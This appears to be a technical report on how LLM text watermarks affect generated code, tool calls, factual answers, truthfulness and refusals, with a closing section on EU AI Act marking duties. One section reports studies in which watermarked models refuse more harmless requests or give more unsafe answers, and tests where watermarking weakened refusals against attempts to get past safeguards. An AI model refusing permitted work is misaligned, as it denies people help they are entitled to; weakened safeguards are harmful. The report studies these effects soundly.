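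A distribution-preserving watermark does no damage on average, but it can't produce a strong signal in the example program either. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal2*, prove that such a watermark can't yield more evidence per token than the entropy it removes from the choice. Each token in the program has 0.011 bits of entropy, so the whole program has 2.3 bits, which is less than the 6.6 bits needed for evidence that would arise by chance only once in a hundred times.

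Detection is even more limited than those figures suggest. The right program makes up 82% of the output with or without the watermark. To keep false alarms on the model's unmarked programs at 1%, a detector can flag the right program under only about 1% of keys. Even if it flagged every program with an error, it would catch at most 19% of the marked programs, nearly all of which would contain errors.

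Real programs leave more freedom than this. In *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals*, Yu, Liu and Li (2026) measured the entropy of output from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open model for code. Names and literal values had consistently higher entropy than keywords, operators and brackets. Comments leave even more choice, since they are ordinary prose. A watermark on code therefore depends mostly on names, literal values and comments.

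### What Anthropic means by "isn't applied"

Anthropic writes that where code would break if Claude chose a different term, the watermark "isn't applied". The published SynthID-Text algorithm has no separate rule for code or for facts, so this may not mean that the software switches the watermark off for such tokens. In the worked example, the key has no effect in 99.8% of matches but can make the wrong token win in the rest.

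The wrong token is seldom chosen after 30 rounds. In each round where the two tokens get different bits, the wrong token's probability roughly doubles if it wins and is squared if it loses. Losing the first such round takes it from 0.1% to one in a million, and it needs ten wins in a row to get past 50%. The chance of ten straight wins is about one in a thousand, which matches the probability the model originally gave the token.

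Anthropic may have added a cutoff that leaves nearly certain tokens unmarked. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no provider discloses whether it uses one. According to Anthropic's help page, the watermark applies to all text from supported models, including in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The page lists no exemption for code.

A cutoff would not change average correctness for a two-candidate tournament, because an ordinary random draw also picks the wrong token 0.1% of the time. It would make a large difference for a red–green watermark. In the example, exempting every token would bring the success rate from 62% back to 82%, but it would also remove the watermark.

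Anthropic's claim is weaker where the model is unsure of the right answer. Software can use the probabilities to measure the model's uncertainty, but not to determine how many options would work. Suppose the model gives the correct operator, "<", a probability of 60% and "<=" 40%. The choice has 0.97 bits of entropy, so the watermark acts on it almost as strongly as on the choice between "overcast" and "grey", even though "<=" would break the program.

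Averaged over keys, the program still gets "<" 60% of the time. So if Claude's watermark preserves the distribution, its effect on code is negligible on average. It would be negligible "by definition", as Anthropic puts it, only if every token the model is reasonably likely to choose were also harmless to the program.

A model watermarked with a single key could also repeat the same mistake across many programs. Programmers often use stock phrases such as "for i in range(", so the same windows recur. If the model normally makes a particular mistake after such a phrase 10% of the time, then with a Gumbel watermark and a fixed key it would make that mistake every time under one key in ten and never under the other nine. SynthID-Text with 30 rounds behaves almost the same way. Masking repeated windows within a response doesn't prevent this, because the first use in each new program is still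 watermarked.

### Marking only the open choices

*Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) showed early on how much a red–green watermark can damage code. In one example, the model's most likely token after "return" was "sum", as in the correct solution. The watermark key put "sum" on the red list and "mean" on the green list, so the sampler produced "mean" and the program failed.

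The remedy, SWEET, adds the green bonus only when the entropy of the next-token distribution exceeds a threshold. The detector also ignores low-entropy tokens, which makes detection easier because these forced tokens add noise but no evidence.

Suppose a program has 100 tokens, of which 80 are forced and 20 are open, and half the vocabulary is green. About 40 of the forced tokens will be green by chance, along with perhaps 18 of the open ones. Counting all 100 tokens gives 58 green and a z-score of 1.6, while counting only the 20 open ones gives 18 green and a z-score of 3.6. But if the threshold is so high that only five tokens are counted, the z-score is just 2.2 even if all five are green. Lee and colleagues found that as they raised the threshold, detection first improved and then declined, as in this example, while the pass rate approached that of the unmarked model.

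They tested StarCoder, an open code model, on HumanEval, MBPP and DS-1000 (a set of data-science problems). For each method, they looked for the highest pass rate while keeping at least a 90% chance that a watermarked program would score higher on the detector than a human-written one. The detection rates below are at a 5% false-alarm rate, which is looser than the usual 1%.

| Benchmark | Pass rate, no watermark | Pass rate, red–green | Pass rate, SWEET | Detected, red–green | Detected, SWEET |
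|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 33.4% | 25.3% | 32.6% | 65% | 84% |
| MBPP | 37.8% | 24.2% | 33.2% | 72% | 55% |
| DS-1000 | 26.3% | 8.6% | 18.8% | 79% | 65% |

On MBPP and DS-1000, SWEET had a higher pass rate but a lower detection rate, so the table exaggerates its advantage there. Comparing the methods at nearly equal pass rates is fairer. On MBPP, at pass rates of about 34%, the detector detected 59% of SWEET's programs and 18% of those with the basic watermark. On DS-1000, at pass rates of about 24%, it detected 38% of SWEET's programs and 15% of those with the basic watermark.

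Lee and colleagues also tested EXP-EDIT, a distribution-preserving watermark. Its pass rates stayed within 0.3 points of the unmarked model's on all three benchmarks, but the detector identified only 4% to 9% of its programs at a 5% false-positive rate, which is close to guessing. Those tests used a low temperature, as is common for code. Setting the temperature to 1 and removing the top-p limit raised detection to between 33% and 43%, but also lowered the unmarked model's HumanEval pass rate from 33.4% to 18.3%. The watermark did no visible harm at either temperature, but raising the temperature to make it detectable would have made the model's code much worse.

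To know which tokens to count, SWEET's detector has to run a language model over the program, ideally with the original prompt, which it rarely has. Lee and colleagues replaced the prompt with generic openings such as "def solution(*args):". Detection got worse but was still better than with the basic red–green watermark. They also found that the detector could use a smaller model from the same family as the one that wrote the code, with little loss.

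Renaming variables is a bigger problem, because variable names make up a large share of the high-entropy tokens. After Lee and colleagues renamed every variable in a set of marked programs, the chance that a marked program outscored a human-written one fell to about 80%. Exempting low-entropy tokens concentrates the watermark in the parts of a program that a programmer can most easily change.

Yu and colleagues use grammar instead of entropy to decide where to mark. Their software parses the unfinished program and adds no bonus to tokens that would break the language's rules. Among the valid green tokens, keywords and operators get the basic bonus δ, while names and literals get a larger one. The detector gives names and literals the same extra weight, so it doesn't need to calculate entropy. In tests on Python, Java and Go code with models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, their method gave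 a better overall trade-off between pass rate and detection than the methods they compared it with.

However, a program can be grammatically valid and still be wrong. "Mean" is as valid as "sum" after "return", and both are names, so this method could even give "mean" a larger bonus than the basic watermark would.

A simpler approach leaves syntax tokens unmarked. Yu and colleagues argue that this fixed rule limits how well a watermark can balance code quality against detection.

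OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, has an "entropy budget", which *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) describes as a limit on how much of the randomness in each choice the key may replace. Sander and colleagues explain that the budget is a fixed fraction of each token's entropy, so the mark fades gradually as the model becomes more certain, with no sharp cutoff. The watermark also preserves the model's probabilities on average, so the budget serves mainly to keep answers varied.

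### Better models leave less to mark

In December 2025, *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* tested how model size affects watermarks on code. Llama models of four sizes rewrote the reference solutions to HumanEval and MBPP while the sampler applied a Gumbel watermark. The paper reports detection rates only for programs that passed their tests, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

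| Model size | Pass rate, temperature 1.0 | Detected | Pass rate, temperature 1.4 | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 59% | 1% | 16% | 29% |
| 3 billion | 81% | 1% | 53% | 13% |
| 8 billion | 92% | 3% | 71% | 29% |
| 70 billion | 92% | 0% | 90% | 0% |

The largest model gave its top tokens such high probability that even a temperature of 1.4 barely lowered its pass rate, and the detector flagged none of its working programs. The watermark could influence more token choices in smaller models, but those models made more mistakes. The pass rates include errors from the rewriting itself, so they don't measure the harm from the watermark alone. Rewriting a finished program also allows less variation than writing a new one.

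The detection rate falls sharply when only working programs are counted. For the smallest model at a temperature of 1.4, the detector caught 72% of all programs but only 29% of the working ones. Failed programs often contain repeated text, which can inflate the detector's score. A study that reports detection over all programs may therefore overstate how well its watermark can be detected in code that people would use.

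The same study compared several watermarks on the 8-billion-parameter model. The Gumbel watermark had the best trade-off between pass rate and detection rate, but no method scored high on both. As the mark got stronger, pass rates fell more steeply with the red–green watermark and SWEET than with Gumbel.

If the pattern continues in frontier models, users have less reason to worry about their code, but detection becomes a bigger concern for providers. Leaving low-entropy tokens out of the count might help, but it never improved detection by more than 20% in the same study's tests on passages from Dickens, since prose has fewer of these tokens than code.

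### Pass rates and detection in 2026

Distribution-preserving watermarks shouldn't lower the average pass rate, but the recent evidence is mixed. Nemecek and colleagues found a three-point loss on Llama but none on Gemma, and *TextSeal* reports that its watermark preserved the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B across 12 benchmarks.

In *RMCW* (2026), every watermark tested on MBPP lowered the pass rate of Llama 3.1 8B. The rate was 36.6% with a Gumbel-type watermark, 35.7% with a red–green one and 34.5% with the paper's own method, which uses error-correcting codes to survive deletions. With 974 problems, the standard error of each figure is about 1.5 points, so the ranking of these three could be due to chance. A fourth method, PRC, reached only 13.3%, which is far too low to be due to chance.

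When a distribution-preserving method does lower the pass rate, the most likely causes are windows that recur within a program and too few keys. Sander and colleagues found that in long reasoning traces on MBPP problems, 34% of positions had a window that had already appeared, compared with 16% for questions answered in prose.

Masking those positions protects the distribution of the whole response but leaves a third of the tokens unmarked. Sander and colleagues tested a way to mark these tokens while still protecting that distribution. The Gumbel watermark chooses each token by a kind of race, in which the token with the shortest random time wins. After one token wins, the time the others still need is as random as it was at the start, so the sampler can continue the same race when the window recurs. On the MBPP traces, this raised detection at 512 tokens by 7.6 percentage points compared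 with masking, with no measurable distortion.

They also compared five distribution-preserving watermarks on MBPP answers, using 256 tokens and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Detection rates were 39% for TextSeal, 46% for textGrain, 50% for SynthID-Text, 55% for TextSeal2 and 59% for AutoMark. In the main test on prose, TextSeal2 reached 91% with only 200 tokens.

Nemecek and colleagues found much weaker detection of SynthID-Text in code. A watermarked program scored higher than an unwatermarked one only 55% of the time on Gemma and 57% on Llama, where chance is 50%. Length probably explains much of the difference, since fewer than 1% of Gemma's programs reached 200 tokens. Everyday coding requests range from one-line fixes to whole files, so neither result applies to all of them.

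Watermarks that carry a message are harder to design because the detector must recover several bits, not just detect whether a watermark is present. *SynMark* (2026) embeds eight bits and keeps the model's most likely token ranked first at positions where syntax matters. CodeLlama-7B passed 19.7% of HumanEval problems with this watermark and 22.0% without it, a difference of about four problems out of 164. With XMark, the strongest competing method, it passed 8.5%.

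### Structured output and tool calls

An AI agent works by making tool calls, which are short structured messages that tell other software to search a database, edit a file or send an email. No one seems to have published error rates for watermarked tool calls. *WorldMark* (2026), which tests watermarks in agents whose memory is a network of linked facts, describes combining watermarking with autonomous agents as largely unexplored. Rieff and colleagues note that their medical tests didn't cover tool use, and that it is unclear whether damage would build up or fade over several turns.

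The arithmetic for a program also applies to a series of tool calls. Suppose an agent makes 50 calls of 40 tokens each, and the model has a 0.01% chance of a fatal error at each token. Without a watermark, or with a two-candidate tournament, all 50 calls are correct 82% of the time. With a red–green watermark at δ = 2, this again falls to about 62%. These figures are pessimistic, because an agent that gets an error message can usually try again.

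Before sampling, many systems exclude tokens that would break the required format. A watermark applied after that step can't produce a missing bracket or an unknown field name. It can still affect the values in the fields, such as a file path, a date or an account number, where a wrong entry may look valid.

Retrying is less useful if the key and the window stay the same. Suppose a call has a 10% chance of failing because of one token after a fixed field name. Two independent attempts would both fail 1% of the time. With a Gumbel watermark and a fixed key, the second attempt uses the same random numbers, so both fail 10% of the time unless the error message changes the model's probabilities. A developer could avoid this by having the model write the fields in a different order when it retries, which would change the window.

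## Whether facts, truthfulness and refusals change

A wrong date or account number can appear in an ordinary answer as easily as in a tool call, and an ordinary answer has no test suite to catch the error. Sampling also affects whether a model repeats a popular myth and whether it answers or declines a request. In each case, two equally fluent continuations can differ greatly in content.

### Copying facts from a document

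Many programs give a model a document and ask it to answer from it, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. A lawyer might ask for the name of a precedent, or a nurse might ask for a glucose reading. In *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how often watermarks change such facts in the answers.

The researchers wrote 1,000 questions and supplied each with a Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer. A quarter of the questions asked for each of four kinds of answer: numbers, dates or times, names or other identifiers, and descriptions such as "relatively minor". Each model answered every question with and without a watermark, using the same prompt and schedule of random seeds in both cases. An answer counted as wrong if it left out a required fact, changed it or contradicted the paragraph.

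A watermark can turn a right answer wrong, but it can also turn a wrong answer right. The researchers therefore report the net loss:

net loss = share of answers that went from right to wrong − share that went from wrong to right

The table shows the net loss for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. The detection rates are at 1% false alarms.

| Watermark | 50% detected | 90% detected | 98% detected |
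|---|---|---|---|
| SWEET | 2.3 | 15.0 | 23.1 |
| Red–green | 2.1 | 12.9 | 22.3 |
| GumbelSoft (a Gumbel variant for more varied answers) | 2.0 | 8.3 | 18.2 |
| DipMark | 0.7 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Gumbel | 0.6 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| SynthID-Text | 0.5 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

Mistral 7B's and Qwen2.5-14B's losses were within two points of Llama's in every case. The red–green watermark reduced the accuracy of numbers and dates more than that of names and descriptions. In one example, it changed a patient's lowest overnight glucose reading from 78 to 73.

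Such errors are hard to spot. In another example, SynthID-Text changed the case name "Doe v. Smith" to "Doe v. Smithson". The wrong answer had a perplexity of 3.31 and the right one 4.17, so choosing the answer with the lower perplexity would have kept the error. Such altered names appeared in 1.7% of the SynthID-Text answers.

The red–green watermark had to be very strong to reach these detection rates, because a short factual answer leaves few choices of wording. At 90% detection, it raised perplexity from 1.45 to 12.98, whereas Ceppi and Sanchez measured a rise of only 18% on web texts at δ = 2. The 12.9-point loss is therefore credible, but it is weak evidence of what a red–green watermark of ordinary strength would do.

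SWEET did slightly worse than the basic red–green watermark, even though it leaves low-entropy tokens unmarked. Ye and colleagues found that many factual tokens have higher entropy than SWEET's threshold. For example, a model may split its probability between two plausible numbers when only one of them is in the document, and SWEET marks tokens like these.

### How a watermark could lead to a wrong fact

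If a document says that a meeting is on May 12, the watermark can lead the sampler to choose "21" even though the model assigned a higher probability to "12". Ye and colleagues call this a token-level perturbation.

They also propose that the watermark could make the right date less likely without acting on the date itself. If the sampler has already written "session" where the document has "meeting", the network may give less weight to the sentence with the date.

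To test this, they measured attention, the set of weights that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. They added up the weights on the tokens that state the fact:

factual attention at step t = Σ A(t, j), with the sum running over every token j that states the fact

They then watermarked the ordinary words of each answer but switched the watermark off whenever the next token was part of a fact. For all six watermarks, factual attention was lower when the watermark in the preceding text was easier to detect. In another test, they asked three questions about one document and changed the position of one of them. Factual attention was lower when the model answered that question later, but position mattered much less without a watermark.

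The results fit the idea that small changes of wording accumulate and lead the model to rely less on its evidence. This is plausible for the red–green watermark, since a strong bonus makes the whole text less natural. The effect is harder to explain for a distribution-preserving watermark, which should produce each opening exactly as often as an unmarked model does, so its openings should not lower attention to the evidence on average.

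### Protecting the facts

Ye and colleagues designed a fix for each route. One uses software to find names, dates, numbers and identifiers in the document and removes the watermark's influence on those tokens. The other raises the attention weights on the same parts of the document. The size of the increase depends on how strongly the answer is watermarked so far and how much of it the model has generated. The researchers fitted this relation on separate data.

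After adding a repair, the researchers adjusted the watermark's strength to restore the previous detection rate. On Llama at 90% detection, protecting the tokens cut the red–green watermark's net loss from 12.9 points to 2.4, and adding the attention repair cut it to 0.9. Across the six watermarks, the two repairs together removed 85% to 94% of the loss. Generation slowed by only about 1%.

The two repairs worked less well on stronger watermarks. At 98% detection, the red–green watermark still lost 6.3 points with both applied. Protecting the tokens also helped less in long answers. After about 70 tokens, most of the red–green watermark's remaining loss came from the earlier wording, which this repair doesn't address.

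At 90% detection, a loss of 9.6 points remained with DoLa and 3.2 points with DeCoRe, two general methods for reducing factual errors. DeCoRe also slowed generation by about a quarter.

The published formula for the token repair removes the bonus from facts in the document but leaves it on every other token, which is puzzling because this can make a correct fact less likely than under an ordinary watermark. Suppose "12", which is in the document, has a probability of 90%, and "21", which isn't, has 10%. An ordinary red–green watermark with δ = 2 and half the vocabulary green lowers "12" to 83% on average over keys. Under the published formula, "12" never gets the bonus while "21" still gets it half the time, so "12" falls to 72% on average. Since the repair worked so well in practice, the software probably switches the watermark off for every candidate wherever a fact is expected, as in the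 attention experiment.

Ye and colleagues also did not test the attention repair on a model without a watermark. They compared the repaired answers with ordinary unwatermarked ones. Directing a model towards the facts in a document might make it more accurate even without a watermark, so part of the recovery may be a general improvement that offsets the damage from the watermark.

### Why distribution-preserving methods lost accuracy too

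The proof for distribution-preserving watermarks implies no net loss on average over keys. But DipMark, the Gumbel watermark and SynthID-Text lost between 2.4 and 7.3 points at 90% detection on the three models.

Chance doesn't explain losses of this size. For three further watermarks, Ye and colleagues reported how many answers changed in each direction. With the distribution-preserving method Unbiased, 71 of 1,000 answers went from right to wrong and 35 went from wrong to right. If the watermark made no difference on average, those 106 changes would split about evenly, and a gap this wide would occur less than once in a thousand tries. With TextSeal, 77 answers went from right to wrong and 38 went from wrong to right.

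However, the paper's 95% interval for Unbiased, 3.1 to 3.9 points, is too narrow, since those counts imply one from about 1.6 to 5.6. The losses of 0.5 to 0.7 points at 50% detection could easily be due to chance. The study has no seed control, and if it compared every watermark with the same unmarked answers, one lucky unmarked run would make all the watermarks look slightly harmful.

Such a loss has four possible causes: a distortionary setting, too few keys, repeated contexts and a mismatched baseline. Repeated contexts are the easiest to rule out. The sampling settings stopped the model from repeating any three-token sequence within an answer, so a window of three or more tokens could not recur.

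An unlucky key also probably isn't the whole explanation. The researchers don't report how many keys they used, and a single key could well shift accuracy by a point or two. But a key should raise accuracy about as often as it lowers it, and accuracy fell with all five distribution-preserving methods.

The sampling settings are the remaining possible explanation. Verma and colleagues note that the Gumbel watermark has no strength control, so they varied the temperature instead. Ye and colleagues don't explain how they raised the same watermark's detection rate from 50% to 98%. They used the same sampling settings for marked and unmarked answers except in experiments that varied strength or detectability. This experiment varied both, so the settings may have differed.

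A rough calculation suggests that something else did change. Unmarked answers had a perplexity of 1.45, which implies at most 0.54 bits of entropy per token. If all that entropy came from choices between two equally likely words, the basic Gumbel detector would need about 75 tokens to detect half the answers, 190 to detect 90% and 280 to detect 98%. Answers were limited to 300 tokens, and the samples in the paper are only a line or two long. The researchers may have loosened the sampling settings for the marked answers, used distortionary versions of the methods, or run the detector on several answers at once.

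Looser sampling alone could cause the whole loss of accuracy. Suppose the model assigns a 95% probability to the right date and 5% to a wrong one. The baseline's temperature of 0.7 lowers the wrong date's probability to about 1.5%, and its top-p of 0.9 then excludes that date, so the unmarked model always writes the right one. A watermarked model that sampled from the original probabilities would write the wrong date 5% of the time, even if the watermark preserved those probabilities exactly.

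The token repair, which switches the watermark off at the facts, cut the Gumbel watermark's loss from 3.7 points to 1.1. If the watermark had preserved the baseline's probabilities, the repair would have made no difference on average. As run in this experiment, the watermark must have made the right facts less likely.

Ye and colleagues showed that strong logit-biasing watermarks make factual answers worse. The losses they measured for distribution-preserving methods more likely reflect the settings or the software than the methods themselves. Replacing the keyed numbers with ordinary random ones would be an easy way to test this.

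### Truthfulness at temperature 1

Without a document to copy from, a model relies on what it learned in training, including common mistakes. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite such mistakes. One question asks which animals can add numbers as well as humans.

Verma and colleagues gave these questions to Phi-3-Mini, Mistral 7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama 8B, testing each model without a watermark, with a red–green watermark and with a Gumbel watermark. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, compared each answer with lists of correct and incorrect answers and scored it from 0 (completely false) to 5 (completely true and precise).

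Both watermarks lowered the average score of all four models, and the red–green one lowered it more. Scores also fell on questions with more than one acceptable answer.

The red–green watermark paper's examples use δ = 2 with a quarter of the vocabulary green. If a true continuation has a probability of 90% and a false one 10%, these settings would lower the true one's probability to about 85% on average over keys.

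The Gumbel result needs another explanation. Verma and colleagues argue that the watermark restricts the randomness of sampling and so changes the path each answer takes. But changing the path doesn't make answers worse on average, just as changing the random seed doesn't. They don't report how many keys they used or any repeated runs. If the watermark had no effect, all four models would still score lower by chance about one time in 16.

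Among larger models, Mistral-Small-24B's truthfulness score fell substantially with a watermark, while the scores of Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma 27B barely changed. In a separate comparison of four Qwen2.5 models, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, watermarking lowered truthfulness at every size. The two results for Qwen2.5-14B are compatible only if its loss was small.

All these tests used a temperature of 1, which gives a watermark more influence than the 0.7 that Verma and colleagues describe as typical in practice. When they used a reward model to score answers to 1,024 other prompts, the scores of watermarked and unwatermarked answers differed appreciably only at temperatures above 0.6. Any such effect should therefore be smaller at low temperatures.

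### Refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones

Training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, but some models also decline harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Verma and colleagues collected 680 harmless requests of this kind and 3,819 prompts for testing safety. They recorded how often each model refused the harmless requests and how often it gave an unsafe answer to the others.

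Phi-3-Mini's refusals of harmless requests rose by 14.2% with the red–green watermark and 43.5% with the Gumbel watermark, and it gave fewer unsafe answers. The researchers call this guard amplification. With the same two watermarks, Qwen2-7B's refusals fell by 7.0% and 9.1% respectively, and its unsafe answers rose by 1.2% and 3.9%. They call this guard attenuation. Llama 8B and Mistral 7B refused harmless requests about as often as they did without a watermark but gave more unsafe answers.

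The paper doesn't make clear whether these figures are percentage points or relative changes, and the difference is large. Without a watermark, Phi-3-Mini refused about 100 of the 680 harmless requests.

| Watermark | Refusals if the rise is in percentage points | Refusals if the rise is relative |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 100 | about 100 |
| Red–green | about 197 | about 114 |
| Gumbel | about 396 | about 144 |

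If the changes are read as relative, the red–green result could be chance, since two runs without a watermark could easily differ by 14 refusals. The Gumbel result is too large to be chance on either reading.

Larger size did not reliably protect models from the effects of watermarking. Mistral-Small-24B and Gemma 27B gave more unsafe answers with either watermark. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models were less sensitive to the red–green watermark but more sensitive to the Gumbel one.

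### How one key could shift many refusals

The biggest change came from the Gumbel watermark, which seems odd because that watermark preserves the model's probabilities on average across keys. Using a single key could explain the change, because the first few words of a response often determine whether the model refuses.

Chat software puts the same marker before each of the model's answers, so with a short window the first word gets the same random numbers in every conversation. Suppose that word is a choice between one that begins a refusal, with probability p, and one that begins an answer. Let u(R) and u(A) be their keyed numbers. By the Gumbel rule, the refusal wins when u(R) raised to the power 1/p exceeds u(A) raised to the power 1/(1 − p). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

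refuse if p > t, where t = log u(R) / (log u(R) + log u(A))

The key therefore sets a threshold t, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The model refuses every request whose refusal probability exceeds t and answers the rest.

If 100 harmless requests had refusal probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 30%, an ordinary sampler would refuse about 15 of them. With a Gumbel watermark, the key sets a threshold, and the model refuses every request whose refusal probability is above it. For 70% of keys, the threshold is above 30% and the model refuses none. With a threshold of 12% it refuses 60, and with a threshold of 3% it refuses 90. The average over all keys is still 15. In this simplified case, a moderately unlucky key is enough to produce a jump as large as Phi-3-Mini's.

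A low threshold would increase refusals of both harmless and harmful requests, and a high one would reduce both. That matches the pattern in Phi-3-Mini and Qwen2-7B. The two models also divide text into tokens differently, so the same key can increase refusals in one and reduce them in the other.

On average over keys, a red–green watermark would make the model refuse more harmless requests and fewer harmful ones. With δ = 2 and a quarter of the vocabulary green, a refusal probability of 5% rises to about 8.5%, and one of 95% falls to about 91.5%.

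Verma and colleagues suggest that the words a model needs to refuse may fall on the red list more often in models with stronger safety training. But the hash doesn't depend on how a model was trained, so this can happen only by chance under a particular key. Repeating the test with a few dozen keys would show how much of the change averages out.

Even if changes in refusals average out across keys, users of a provider that keeps one key for months would experience that key's effect the whole time. The provider could measure refusals under the key before deploying it, or leave the first few words of each answer unmarked. The vLLM setting that skips windows overlapping the prompt already does something similar.

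### Choosing the best of several answers

Verma and colleagues propose a repair that needs no new training. The software generates n watermarked answers, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

They assume that scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the watermark lowers the average score by ε. The best of n answers then scores, compared with one unmarked answer:

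expected difference ≥ σ · √(log n) / √(π · log 2) − ε

With two answers, the first term is 0.56σ. If the watermark lowers the score by less than that, choosing the better of two answers makes up for it. The gain grows slowly with n, reaching about 1.03σ for four normally distributed scores.

In the tests, using a reward model to choose the better of two watermarked answers recovered most of the lost truthfulness, and choosing from four made all four models at least as truthful as they were without the watermark. The method also reduced unsafe answers and, for most models, refusals of harmless requests. A second reward model gave similar results. Choosing the answer with the lowest perplexity didn't work, and with the red–green watermark it didn't improve the reward at all.

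The comparison favours the repair because it sets the best of several watermarked answers against a single unmarked one. An unmarked model would also improve with four attempts. By the paper's formula, the gap between the two models would still be ε if both had the same number of attempts, so the repair compensates for the watermark's damage without removing it.

Generating several answers and choosing one also takes two to four times as much computation, plus running the reward model. Verma and colleagues argue that the delay is modest because a server can generate the answers in parallel. But the software has to finish all the answers before it can choose one, so users could no longer watch the text appear word by word. For a model that writes long reasoning traces, repeating the whole trace for each answer would add a lot of computation.

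A Gumbel watermark with a fixed key always gives the same response to the same prompt, which leaves no alternatives to choose from, so Verma and colleagues added a real random draw after the keyed noise. The altered method changes the model's word probabilities. A word that the model gives a 90% probability has an average probability of about 82% under this method. A provider that adopted it would give up the guarantee that made the Gumbel watermark attractive, which is that word probabilities stay the same on average.

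Detection hardly changed when the software chose between two answers. On Llama 8B, the detector missed 6.4% of red–green answers with this choice and 6.5% without it. For Gumbel answers, it missed 3.3% with the choice and 2.5% without it. But these tests had false-alarm rates of 4% to 10%, so they don't show what would happen at the usual 1%.

If a single key caused most of the change in refusals, choosing keys more carefully would remedy it with less compute than best-of-n selection. Best-of-n selection makes more sense for a red–green watermark, whose damage doesn't average out over keys.

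### The research behind the guardrail headlines

In September 2026, the technology site TechRadar reported findings that watermarking could make models less secure (Hale, 2026, *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable*). The findings came from Lasso Security's *The Provenance Tax*, published a day earlier. Lasso sells security software for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in the risks it describes.

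The company tested SynthID-Text in its non-distortionary configuration. In the tests that involved attempts to get past a model's safeguards, the watermark weakened refusals.

According to Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Lasso*, the company ran seven models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that checks whether a model calls the right tool with the right values. Six of the seven scored lower on some tasks when their output was watermarked. If the watermark had no effect on average, at least six of seven would score lower about one time in 16, so the count alone is weak evidence of a general decline.

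Lasso Security also counted how often watermarked and unwatermarked runs differed on the same task, since gains and losses can cancel out in an overall score. On some models, adding the watermark changed behaviour more than changing the temperature did.

Comparing the watermark with a change in temperature alone makes the watermark look more disruptive than it is. If the seed stays the same, the sampler reuses the same random numbers, so most choices stay the same. Suppose the model prefers one tool to another by 60% to 40% at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 raises the preference to 64%, so with the same random number the choice changes only about 4% of the time. Fresh random numbers change it 48% of the time, with or without a watermark. The watermark should therefore be compared with a seed control, in which only the seed changes.

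The tests used temperatures of 0.001, 0.7 and 1. At 0.001, a watermark can change almost nothing, so any sizeable difference there would point to a fault in the software or the set-up.

Lasso Security found that the effect of watermarking depended on both the model and the key, which is expected when a guarantee holds only on average over keys. A developer whose agent acts on a watermarked model's output depends on the one key the provider chose, and usually cannot test others.

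## Whether the duty to mark text conflicts with honesty or capability

Users can't choose the key behind a provider's watermark, and Claude's users can't turn the watermark off. Anthropic says it marks Claude's text to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act would conflict with capability if it forced providers to make their models less accurate, and with honesty if it forced them to mislead users about the watermark's effects. It requires less marking than Anthropic applies, but it sets no limit on how much a mark may damage the text.

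### What the AI Act requires

In the European Union's AI Act, Article 50(2) (*Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*) requires companies that provide systems for generating audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The duty doesn't apply where a system only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the material it receives.

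The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. An amendment called the AI Omnibus gave systems already on the market until 2 December, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), so they must now comply too. Companies outside the EU must comply if people use the output there, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

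Article 50(2) doesn't prescribe a technique. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list watermarks, metadata, cryptographic proofs of origin, logs and fingerprints as options, alone or in combination. The guidelines show how the Commission reads the Act, but they aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

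On that reading, the duty excludes several kinds of output in which a changed token can do the most harm.

| Output | Does the marking duty apply? |
|---|---|
| Essays, reports and stories | Yes |
| Summaries, and rewrites that change style, structure and meaning | Yes |
| Corrections of grammar and light polishing | No |
| Translations | No |
| Source code, including comments that form part of it | No |
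| An agent's intermediate reasoning and web requests | No |
| Single words, image captions and other very short outputs | No |

Nemecek and colleagues write that code falls under the same detectability duty as other text, but the Commission's guidelines contradict this. If a watermark makes programs fail or an agent's reasoning loop, the provider can leave those outputs unmarked without breaking the law as the Commission reads it.

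Anthropic nevertheless applies its watermark in Claude Code and to translations. This may be partly because a single answer often mixes code with explanation, so providers would need software to identify which passages the duty covers. But the law doesn't require them to solve that engineering problem by marking everything.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Companies can show that they comply by voluntarily signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted. The Code is much more specific about text than the Act is. Signatories must put an imperceptible watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens. Free-form text means plain characters, as in a chat window, with no file to hold metadata. Text inside a Word document, PDF or web page file needs signed metadata as well as a watermark.

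Texts shorter than 200 tokens are exempt. The European Commission's first draft, *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), asked for advice on marking very short texts because marking them "would reduce their quality". The final Code instead exempts them because a detector often can't find a watermark in so few tokens with even basic reliability.

The exemption for short answers is hard to use with a sampling-time watermark, because the provider can't tell at the first word whether an answer will pass 200 tokens. The provider could leave the first 200 tokens of every answer unmarked, but then those tokens would give the detector no evidence. Most providers will probably mark short answers too.

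The Code also sets "quality requirements" for the mark and its detector. Signatories must measure the detector's error rates on texts of different lengths and subjects, and test whether the mark survives edits such as paraphrasing. They don't have to compare marked text with unmarked text for accuracy, style or variety. A provider could therefore pass the Code's tests with a strong red–green watermark that makes its model misstate facts.

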